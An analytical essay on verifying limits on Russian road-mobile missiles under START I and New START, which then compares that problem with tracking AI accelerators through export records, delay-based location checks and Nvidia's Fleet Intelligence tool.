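#### Unlimited spare missiles

Eighteen days after the signing, the arms control specialist Christopher Ford pointed out in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (2010) that the treaty limited deployed missiles and all launchers, but not spare missiles or the warheads on them. Ford imagined a mobile launcher that could fire, reload out of sight and fire again, followed by vehicles carrying as many armed reloads as Russia liked. The United States could not do the same because it had no mobile missiles.

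The administration responded, in the fact sheet from the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, that the limit of 800 restrained breakout by restricting the launchers available for spare missiles. This is a good answer to the fear of a larger force, because a side with a thousand extra missiles and 100 empty launchers could have only 100 extra missiles ready to fire. New START was stricter in this respect than START I for a side at the limit of 700.

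Ford was mistaken to think that the treaty did not limit reloads for mobile launchers "in any way". The limit on launchers does not prevent reloading, because a launcher that has fired can be used again, but other provisions restrict it. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes, an agreed statement attached to the treaty banned systems designed for rapid reload. Article IV also confined spare missiles to declared facilities and to journeys between them, so a spare missile that followed a launcher around a forest would have broken that rule.

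New START still left some room for abuse. START I had required missile storage sites to be at least 100 kilometres from deployment areas, but Article IV of New START set no minimum distance between a storage site and a base. A spare missile could also be in transit for 30 days. The Congressional Research Service doubted that this mattered in practice, because crews would have to load large missiles in the field during a nuclear war, and Russia had not practised doing so. The administration had the better case overall on spare missiles, though a generous numerical limit would have burdened Russia little and settled most of the dispute.

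#### Missiles on trains

Ford also objected to the protocol's definition of a mobile launcher as a mechanism that raises and launches the missile, together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. Unlike a truck, a railway wagon needs a locomotive to move it. Ford argued that if a launcher on a wagon was not a mobile launcher, Russia might be able to build any number of missile trains outside the treaty's limits.

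Supporters of the treaty relied on a broader definition. Article II limits ICBM launchers, and the protocol defines these as devices intended or used to contain, prepare and launch an ICBM, which includes a launcher on a railcar. The treaty did not define rail-mobile launchers separately because neither side had any. Russia had retired its SS-24s, and the last base for its missile trains had closed in 2007. If missile trains returned, the two sides could settle the details in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

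The supporters were right that missile trains would count. Ford conceded that Article II alone gave them "a decent argument", and it would be strange for a treaty that limits every ICBM launcher to exempt those carried by rail.

But the narrow definition left a practical problem. Under Article III, a new mobile launcher begins to count when it first leaves the factory, and a new silo when workers install and close its door. A launcher on a rail wagon is not a silo, and under the protocol's wording it was not a mobile launcher either, so Article III set no starting point for it. If Russia had begun building missile trains, the commission would then have had to agree on a starting point and on inspection rules. One more line in the definition would have avoided this. The flaw did no harm, because Russia deployed no missile trains before the treaty expired.

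#### Open displays

*New START*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists open displays among START I's verification measures. The New START treaty left them out.

The usual reasons for simplification do not explain well why New START dropped displays. A display was cheap because it needed no foreign visitors or permanent buildings. START I's displays also covered heavy bombers, so the United States had to respond to requests too. Displays would have been less informative under New START, which let launchers move freely, because they could no longer be combined with a boundary around the base. But a display could still have shown whether a basing area held more launchers than the database listed, without using up an inspection.

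### Suspension and expiry

Both sides met the treaty's limits by February 2018, and in February 2021 they extended it for five years. They had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never resumed.

In August 2022, according to NTI, Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that it was suspending inspections. It blamed U.S. travel restrictions, imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine, for preventing Russian inspectors from working on American territory. The two sides planned to discuss a restart in Cairo that November, but Russia postponed the meeting the day before it was due to begin.

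On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia's Defence Ministry said it would keep to the limits on deployed warheads and delivery vehicles and continue to announce test launches of ballistic missiles. The United States called the suspension unlawful, and on 1 June it announced it would withhold its own twice-yearly data and its notices on the status and location of American forces.

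The suspension did more damage to New START than it would have to a treaty that relied mainly on satellites. Once the notices stopped, the database could not show which missiles had left the factory, where they had gone or which launchers they were on, and there were no inspectors to read the identifiers. Russia could promise to stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but the United States had lost the treaty's means of checking. American satellites could still photograph bases, but the treaty set no boundary for them to monitor and gave the United States no right to see under the roofs.

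In September 2025, Russia proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States did not respond. New START expired on 5 February 2026 after 15 years in force, nearly six of them without inspections.

No other treaty now limits how many road-mobile launchers Russia or the United States can have, or where they can go. When New START ended, so did its bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and on hiding launchers from them in ways that impede verification. The 1988 agreement on missile launches did not depend on New START, but it requires notice only when a side fires a missile, which does not help the other side count launchers.

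## What the record shows

The compliance disputes over mobile missiles under START I were mostly about where Russia kept its launchers and what inspectors could measure, and few were about how many it had. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005), a report to Congress, describes these disputes. It covered START in more detail than earlier editions because the law required officials to list every compliance question they could make public. The long list is therefore weak evidence that Russian conduct had become worse.

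The full text, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted, confirms that Russia and the other Soviet successor states met the treaty's main limits. By December 2001, the four states together had 1,136 deployed launchers (the limit was 1,600) and 5,518 warheads (the limit was 6,000). But officials found that Russia had broken several of the rules for mobile missiles. Russia had 306 deployed SS-25s in January 2005.

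### Launchers without shelters

Russia ran short of money before it could finish the shelters in one restricted area at each of two bases, Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola. It kept the 18 launchers meant for those areas, nine per base, in the bases' maintenance facilities. There, American inspectors could not carry out their usual checks on the launchers, and the United States could not have them displayed to its satellites.

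In June 1999, Russia proposed ways to give inspectors and satellites access to the launchers where they stood. The United States accepted one version in August 2000, in a statement to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission that the US State Department later published. Whenever the United States inspected one of these maintenance facilities or asked for a display there, Russia had to open any shelters, finished or not, in the matching restricted area at the same time.

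The timing mattered because each group of nine launchers could now be at either of two sites. If American satellites had photographed the maintenance facility on Monday and the restricted area on Thursday, Russia could have kept nine extra launchers at whichever site was closed that day. Opening both at once prevented this. The maintenance facility could also hold two spare launchers, so a correct count was at most 11 there and none in the restricted area.

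Washington planned to review the concession after about two years and warned that it would end the arrangement if Russia housed launchers this way at other restricted areas or limited the agreed access. Russia later moved all 18 launchers away from the two bases and closed the restricted areas. In 2005, American officials still concluded that the practice had violated Article VI, but they considered the matter closed.

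Eighteen launchers would have been about 6 percent of Russia's force in 2005, so the breach of the location rules was sizeable. But Russia had declared the launchers, and the arrangement let the United States count them. The case shows that a state can break a location rule because it cannot afford to comply, and that a temporary substitute for the rule can preserve most of its value.

### The "break-in" area

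The second finding concerned new mobile launchers. Their owner had five days to report that a launcher had left its factory and entered the count. According to the text posted by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia had moved some new launchers to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles from the factory without reporting their exit. American officials concluded in 2005 that this violation was continuing.

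The name suggests that crews were running in new vehicles before the army accepted them. If so, the launchers entered the count late, and the average number missing from it at any time was

$$U = rt$$

where *r* is the number of launchers built per year and *t* the time each spent undeclared, in years. A factory that built ten launchers a year and kept each in the break-in area for two months would have had fewer than two missing from the count on an average day.

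The violation was more worrying than this small number suggests because it affected the number of launchers built, the weakest entry in the production ledger. An analyst could not tell a launcher that had left for a test drive from one that had left for a secret base until it came back. But the United States did discover the practice, probably through satellites or other intelligence, since it had no monitors at launcher factories.

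The Washington Times (2010) described the finding as "Moscow's failure to account for road-mobile ICBMs", which makes it sound much broader than it was. American officials had accused Russia of failing to declare certain launchers on time, not of losing track of its mobile force or hiding part of it.

### What was inside the canister

Inspectors could measure a launch canister to confirm which type of missile it held. Russia did not let them measure SS-24 canisters inside rail-mobile launchers, and similar disputes arose over the SS-25 and SS-27 canisters on trucks.

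In March 2002, the two sides reached a compromise on road-mobile missiles, and the US State Department published it with other commission statements. Each year, American inspectors could measure one SS-25 canister on a launcher, and one canister for each variant and each new type of mobile missile. They chose which launcher to examine. Russia would also provide photographs of parts that linked each kind of canister to its launcher.

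If 15 of the 306 deployed SS-25 launchers had carried a different missile, each year's single measurement, taken at random, would have had about a 5 percent chance of finding one. The photographs were probably more useful, because inspectors could compare them with any launcher they saw. But by 2005 the two sides had not yet put the arrangement into practice for the SS-27, and American officials still considered Russia's refusal on the SS-24 a breach of the inspection rules.

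Another dispute was about warhead covers. Russia could cover the warheads during an inspection, but some covers were so large that inspectors could not confirm that a missile carried only its permitted number, which was one for the SS-25. If every SS-25 in 2005 had secretly carried a second warhead, Russia would have had 306 undeclared warheads without building any more launchers.

Russia sometimes used radiation detectors to show that other objects on a missile were not nuclear, which settled some of the American concerns. In February 2006, it also held a three-day demonstration for American inspectors at its SS-25 base at Vypolzovo. The Defense Department's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXX* (2007) records that both sides signed a report on the results.

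The two sides also disagreed about launchers that carried training models of missiles. Russia argued that it could keep them at any declared facility, while the United States argued that they had to stay at training facilities. In July 1999, Washington said it would not object to up to 20 of them at the Plesetsk test range, but it withdrew that statement a year later. Satellites could not tell training models from real missiles, so the American position, by limiting where the models could lawfully be, would have made a photograph of a launcher anywhere else more revealing.

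Russia also had a complaint, about the US Peacekeeper, which the treaty classed as a mobile missile. It wanted the United States to destroy its Peacekeepers completely, under the procedure for mobile ICBMs. The United States maintained that the procedure applied only to the missile's first stage. When the commission met in December 2000 to sign an agreement on destroying Ukraine's SS-24s, each side restated its position.

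### How the disputes ended

In July 2010, while the Senate was considering New START, the State Department published its first compliance report in five years. Its main conclusion was that Russia had kept to START I's central limits for all 15 years (Collina and Crail, 2010, *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*). Several disputes were still open when the treaty expired. Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, called these minor technical matters. She said the two sides had resolved the most important ones, including those over the movement of SS-27 launchers and the inspection of warheads.

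The Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance* (2010) also lists the movement of road-mobile missiles among the resolved issues. This was probably the dispute about the break-in area, since the SS-27 was the new mobile missile at the time. Neither account identifies the dispute or gives the terms of the settlement, so it is hard to tell whether Russia began to declare the launchers on time or the United States accepted a different procedure.

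Gottemoeller also said, according to Collina and Crail, that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. That was wrong, because in 2005 the State Department used the word "violate" about launchers in the break-in area and found that the launchers at Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola breached Article VI. Her narrower claim, that there was "no history of cheating on the central obligations of START", fits the published findings much better.

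Russia answered in August 2010 with its own report on American compliance. It objected, among other things, that the United States had converted five ICBM silos in California to hold missile defence interceptors and could return converted B-1 bombers to nuclear missions. *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis* (Ford, 2010) complained that the Russian report seldom identified the relevant treaty provisions. Ford was a committed critic of the report, but this complaint is reasonable. The American findings on mobile launchers cited the relevant paragraphs, so a reader could at least check the allegation against the rule.

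### Confidence in declared and hidden launchers

In 1992, Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, told senators that American agencies would have difficulty counting non-deployed mobile missiles. In 2010, as secretary of defense, he told them he was confident New START could be verified. These statements are compatible because the official test for a treaty was "effective verification", which does not require finding every missile. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, had told senators in 1988 that the term meant the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit.

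By that standard, a treaty can pass even if the count might miss a few launchers. Calling a treaty "effectively verifiable" therefore combines two judgments that are better made separately.

Inspectors could check declared launchers against the data, so confidence about them could be high. Even the violations at Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola involved launchers that the United States could locate and count.

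Confidence that there were no hidden launchers had to rest on other evidence, such as a photograph, an intercepted message or a defector. If each of *n* hidden launchers has an independent chance *p* of discovery every year, the chance that all of them stay hidden for *y* years is

$$P = (1-p)^{ny}$$

If each launcher had a 1 percent chance of being discovered each year, five launchers would have about a 47 percent chance of all staying hidden for START I's full 15 years. For 50 launchers, the chance would be about one in 1,900. That second figure is too low, because launchers in the same tunnel would tend to be found together. Still, 15 years without a published allegation of a hidden force seems to be strong evidence against a large one but only weak evidence against a handful of launchers.

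Inspections also corrected overestimates. After American inspectors visited Russian bases and learned how the force worked, some earlier American estimates of Soviet weapons production turned out to be too high. Without such access, an intelligence agency may overestimate an adversary's forces as a precaution, and its government may then build weapons to match missiles that do not exist.

American commanders continued to value this access under New START. According to the Congressional Research Service, General John Hyten, who led U.S. Strategic Command, testified in February 2019 that the treaty's monitoring gave the United States visibility into Russian nuclear forces. He supported the treaty even though he was worried about new Russian weapons outside it.

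### After the declarations stopped

Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 tested how much the United States could learn without Russian data. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) states that officials could not give Russia's total numbers of strategic weapons or details of its reductions. They had also lost a principal source of information about which weapons Russia had destroyed or converted. Without Russian declarations, there is no official figure for the number of mobile launchers Russia has today.

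American officials could still make broader judgments. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they concluded in successive reports that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. They added that Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

These judgments meet Nitze's test reasonably well, since a small excess would not change the military balance, but they are much less precise than the old database of individual missiles. An inspector who counted the warheads on a missile could help settle whether there was an excess of "a small number".

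Independent analysts have a similar problem. They can buy satellite photographs of Russian mobile bases, count the shelters and watch for new construction. But START I's limit on shelter space no longer applies, so a base with nine shelters may have six launchers, nine, or twelve with three of them in the forest.

### Could satellites replace the rules?

Better satellites could in principle make declarations unnecessary. Radar satellites can take pictures at night and through cloud, and a large group of them can revisit an area often. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making mobile missiles easier to destroy, using North Korea as an example. But North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the largest deployment area START I allowed. Russia is about 140 times as large, so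 success in North Korea would not show that the same satellites could follow the Russian force.

To follow a truck from one picture to the next, an analyst has to be sure that both show the same truck. The expected number of similar vehicles that could have reached its new position is

$$N = \rho \pi (vT)^2$$

where *ρ* is the number of similar-looking vehicles per square kilometre, *v* their speed and *T* the time between pictures. At 40 kilometres an hour, with one lookalike per 100 square kilometres, *N* reaches one after about eight and a half minutes. If sharper images reduce the lookalikes to one per 10,000 square kilometres, the analyst can wait about 85 minutes.

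If each satellite can usefully observe a given area twice a day, and the observations are evenly spaced, it would take about 85 satellites to meet the shorter interval and nine to meet the longer one. These figures are illustrative, and a real system would also need to photograph the whole area each time. Resolution matters as much as the number of satellites, because satellites that can tell a launcher from a timber truck don't need to return as often.

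A treaty monitor needs far fewer observations because it does not have to follow each truck. One complete set of pictures of a deployment area gives a count of the launchers in the open. If launchers must stay in their own areas unless the owner reports a relocation, the monitor can photograph one area this week and another next week without counting the same launcher twice. Without area rules like those in START I, the monitor would need more satellites, because it would have to photograph the whole country almost at once or track launchers between pictures.

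Even constant satellite coverage would leave gaps, because radar cannot detect a launcher under the roof of a normal shelter or inside a tunnel, and a track ends when the truck drives in. But satellites have the great advantage of not depending on the owner's declarations. A satellite that happened to be observing the area when an undeclared launcher left a barn could reveal a violation that no inspection of declared bases would find.

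The trouble is that good tracking also helps an attacker. Take again the example force of 288 launchers, with a fifth of them, about 58, on patrol. If a warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive and can destroy any truck within five kilometres, the rough numbers needed to destroy the launchers on patrol are:

| What the attacker knows | Warheads needed |
|---|---|
| Only the eight patrol areas, each of 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometres | 4,000 to 5,100 |
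| Each launcher's position eight and a half minutes before firing, with all launchers moving at 40 kilometres an hour | About 1,500 |
| Each launcher's current position, with all launchers parked until the warheads arrive | 58 |

The middle figure is close to New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, so attacking moving trucks would still use up almost an entire deployed arsenal. But crews have to stop to rest and refuel, and the last figure shows how vulnerable the trucks would be if an enemy knew when they had stopped. A government that feared this might keep its launchers moving in a crisis, or fire them early.

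START I's relocation notices avoided this problem because the owner reported its launchers' positions only after they had moved on. A country that tracks launchers with its own satellites knows their positions immediately, and a promise to use them only for verification would not reassure the other side. Owners of mobile missiles would have good reason to respond with decoys, camouflage, tunnels and jamming, which would also make their launchers harder to count.

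## How AI accelerators move, and how their location can be checked

Satellites can photograph a mobile missile launcher because it is a very large truck that its crew has to drive outdoors to train. An AI accelerator is used inside a building, and one person can carry several in a backpack. A monitor counting accelerators therefore has to rely mostly on sales records, site visits and the chips' replies to electronic messages.

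### Chips, servers and racks

Nvidia's H100 accelerator, introduced in 2022, weighs about 1.2 kilograms as a single plug-in card. Data centres more often buy H100s in servers that hold eight. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips often come in racks of 72.

| Property | Road-mobile launcher (SS-25) | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Around 100 tonnes with its missile | About 1.2 kg for a card, 130 kg for a server of eight, 1.4 tonnes for a rack of 72 |
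| Number | 306 deployed in January 2005 | Millions |
| Owner | One country's missile force | Companies, universities and governments in many countries |
| Civilian use | None | Most of its use |
| Visible from above | Whenever it is in the open | Never, though a large data centre is |
| Makers | One country's arms industry | A few chip designers, more server builders and many resellers |
| Needs | A crew, fuel and passable ground | Power, cooling and fast links to other chips |

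By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100-generation accelerators and 3 million Blackwells, according to a company disclosure cited by Epoch AI, a research group. Those 7 million chips amount to about 23,000 for every SS-25 that Russia had deployed in 2005. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the accelerators it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026.

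Those TPUs had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU. A plain count of chips can mislead, just as a count of missiles would if it treated a ten-warhead SS-24 like a single-warhead SS-25. Analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents.

A monitor can tolerate far more missing accelerators than missing launchers. A single hidden SS-25 could destroy a city. One hidden H100 makes no difference to what a country can do with AI, though tens of thousands might. Tracking accelerators is therefore more like auditing a warehouse, where small losses are normal, than accounting for every nuclear weapon.

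Unlike mobile launchers, accelerators also don't depend on secrecy to survive. Large data centres are already in plain view, and their owners mostly worry about trade secrets and break-ins. An owner can usually reveal where its chips are with little harm to itself.

The sales chain for AI accelerators is harder to follow than anything in START I. A few companies design the leading chips, which then spread quickly. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through distributors, only a few of which are large. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer, and instead supply many small resellers around the world.

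### Moving a chip and moving a cluster

Chips are much easier to smuggle than a working cluster, which is a group of accelerators joined by fast cables so that they can work on one task. 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers weigh about 160 tonnes, little more than one and a half SS-25 launchers, and a few lorries could carry them. Running them takes about 13 megawatts for the servers alone, roughly the average demand of 10,000 American homes. It also requires cooling, network equipment and technicians, and setting all this up takes much longer than transporting the servers.

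Monitors can look in satellite pictures for the equipment a cluster needs, such as a new substation and rows of cooling units. But this equipment shows only that a building uses a lot of power. In a country with many lawful data centres, smuggled chips can be installed in one of them, where the extra load is hard to notice. The Soviet Union could in theory have hidden surplus launchers the same way, among the declared ones inside a deployment area.

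Unlike a launcher, an accelerator can also serve a user in another country without moving. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some Chinese firms rent computing power from overseas data centres equipped with Nvidia chips. Even a perfect location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they should be. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that on 16 November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access. Enforcing it requires checking who the customers are, which location tracking cannot do.

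### Chips that went to China

The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. The number of chips smuggled is uncertain because nobody has a full record of where they went.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The figures came from a probabilistic model built on public reporting, including sellers' own claims. Online listings for servers offered around 1,200 accelerators on average, and those for single cards around 400. Together, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers can exaggerate their stock or list the same chips twice, and CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

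Epoch AI later estimated the total number of chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. In indictments and investigative journalism, its analysts found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had been diverted or gone missing. Since much smuggling goes undetected, they modelled the rest and estimated a median total of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of the interval is about the same as the documented total, so the range mainly reflects uncertainty about undetected smuggling.

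Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the gap is consistent with smuggling through Malaysia worth more than $3 billion. But two countries' customs records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of smuggling.

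Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports. Epoch's figures contradict this, since the documented chips alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. Epoch's median estimate of diversion is roughly a third of China's stock, though only about 3 percent of the world's.

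If the median is right and all the smuggled chips were H100s in servers of eight, the servers would weigh about 10,700 tonnes. That is the weight of around 400 full shipping containers, which customs officers could easily miss over several years of trade. Once installed, the servers would draw about 840 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. That would be obvious at a single site, but the chips could be spread across many sites.

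### Where sight was lost

Prosecutors and journalists have described several cases in enough detail to show where the record of the chips' location broke off. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the servers had already left for China when inspectors arrived. Non-working dummy servers stood in their place, repackaged with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. If the allegations are true, the inspectors found the expected serial numbers at the site even though the real servers were gone.

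In a separate case, the Justice Department alleged that smuggling rings moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to a late 2025 article reposted by Vietnam Star.

The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws, and Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling by the company. But the case shows how long chips can go unseen. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after reaching a data centre. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to check its shipments, and Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had come to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to see every box, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang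 acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

In his testimony, Huang acknowledged that chips are smuggled but attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who combine them with other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers.

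American law does little to make anyone track a chip that far. Under the rules that Avellar and Grunewald describe, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must look into warning signs, though, and cannot deliberately avoid learning the facts. Foreign resellers are liable too, but American officials may need another government's help to see their records.

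Official records also don't show how many accelerators a customer has now. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has the quantities listed in licence applications and export filings, which show what a customer has received over time. Most customers don't have to keep an inventory log. In terms of START I's production ledger, BIS can see many of the additions but has no regular count to compare them with.

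### Timing a reply

A chip can help to show where it is by answering a message quickly. Brass and Aarne proposed this delay-based location check for AI accelerators in 2024, in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They preferred it to other methods, such as satellite navigation, which often fails inside data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that satellite navigation signals are too easy to fake.

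The check uses a landmark server, a computer whose position the monitor knows and trusts. It has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
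4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. And since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time *t* cannot have come from further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light in optical fibre is slower, at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the monitor can be sure that the signal used fibre all the way, the bound is a third tighter.

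| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 ms | 200 km | 130 km |
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Suppose a company has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a message. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or in the mainland provinces further north. It could still be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia.

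A server in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need a reply in under one millisecond, rather than 10, to rule out China. This is much harder, because each millisecond of delay, such as the time the chip takes to sign, adds 150 kilometres to the bound. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which applied a similar test to websites, cites earlier measurements in which the edge of the network added about 5 milliseconds. With that delay alone, the test could only show that a chip in the next room was within 750 kilometres. Data centres usually have better connections than this, but a monitor would still want landmark servers close to the chips it is checking.

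A fast reply can show that a chip is near the server, which can clear it of suspicion. A slow reply does not by itself prove that the chip is far away or that its owner moved it, because a long cable route or a busy network can also cause the delay.

### Several servers and one secret key

One server can place the chip only inside a circle, which may include a forbidden country. With several servers, the chip has to be where all the circles overlap, and that area may be much smaller. The 2016 website test used three servers placed around the claimed location. Each one timed messages to the other two as well as to the target, to measure how quickly messages were travelling in that region.

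*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tried the approach on a rented accelerator. It compared the measured times with the true location and with 11 false ones at data centres around the world. The times were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. Excluding the other two would have required servers in other places. One of the 169 servers that replied also reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, presumably because somebody had entered the position wrongly. A few such errors do little harm if most of the servers agree, but a monitor cannot simply use nearby servers and trust their registered positions.

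Software can also combine the times into a best guess of the chip's position, a method that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses. A best guess is more precise than a circle but easier to manipulate. It depends on assumptions about typical network speeds, and an owner can make a connection slower or faster than is typical. Avellar and Grunewald mention both problems. A bound based on the speed of light avoids the second problem, because no signal can travel faster, but it gives larger circles.

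These location checks fail if another device can answer for the chip. The secret key identifies the chip, as START I's identifiers did for mobile missiles, and in both cases the main danger is copying. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but it is too early to tell whether it would work for millions. Stronger physical protection for the key would also help, but a software update cannot add it to chips already sold.

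*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a location check in which the chip does the timing itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The monitor could confirm that the owner was following the rules without learning which building the chip was in.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip smuggled to China will probably send no reply, rather than a slow one, because its new owner can keep it off the internet. The hard part of running such a system is deciding how to interpret a missing reply.

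Most chips that fail to reply will have an innocent explanation. A chip cannot reply while it is in transit, in storage or switched off, and chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults.

Boxes are a bigger problem than faults. Suppose customers receive 40,000 chips a year and each one spends two months in storage before anyone plugs it in. By the same sum that applied to launchers in Russia's "break-in" area, the average number that cannot answer is

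$$U = rt = 40{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 6{,}700$$

A smuggler who took 1,000 chips would go unnoticed for weeks. A deadline would help inspectors catch this sooner. If each chip had to give its first reply within, say, 90 days of leaving the factory, and its owner had to report any later move or fault, a missed deadline would give inspectors a reason to visit. They would also need a list of every chip and its declared owner to tell when a chip had failed to reply.

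The check is still useful because it narrows down where inspectors need to go. If 95,000 of 100,000 chips respond from the right place, a small team can concentrate on the other 5,000.

### Nvidia's software

The idea went from proposal to product fairly quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated such tracking as highly feasible but expected it to take two to four years and to be rather imprecise. By December 2025, Nvidia had built a version and shown it privately, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*. The program was optional for customers, came first to Blackwell chips, and used the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location.

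Nvidia calls its tool Fleet Intelligence. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that customers install a small program on their servers. The program collects basic information about the chips and the servers around them, and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. It does not use satellite navigation and cannot switch chips off. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. These companies can then show BIS auditors which accelerators they have and where. Nvidia also sends staff to check customers' sites after delivery.

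Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators. If the true figure is close to 100,000, that is less than 1.5 percent of the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and the company has sold many more since. The new requirement should raise the share, but it applies to neoclouds, and a smuggler further down the chain who buys boxed servers from a reseller has no reason to install anything. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that fails to comply. An outside auditor would also be more convincing than Nvidia, which would be checking its own customers and has an obvious interest in not finding problems with the large ones.

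### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make the voluntary checks a legal duty. The bill would require a way to verify the location of advanced accelerators after export, and companies would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow facility inspections or company statements in place of delay-based checks. A statement alone would be a weak substitute, since it adds nothing to what the owner already claims.

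The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It had not become law by 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the pending measures as much as a 65 percent chance of passing. On 17 November, the Commerce Department announced limits on exports of advanced chips to Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, The Standard reports. Such limits are less targeted than tracking because they also stop honest buyers.

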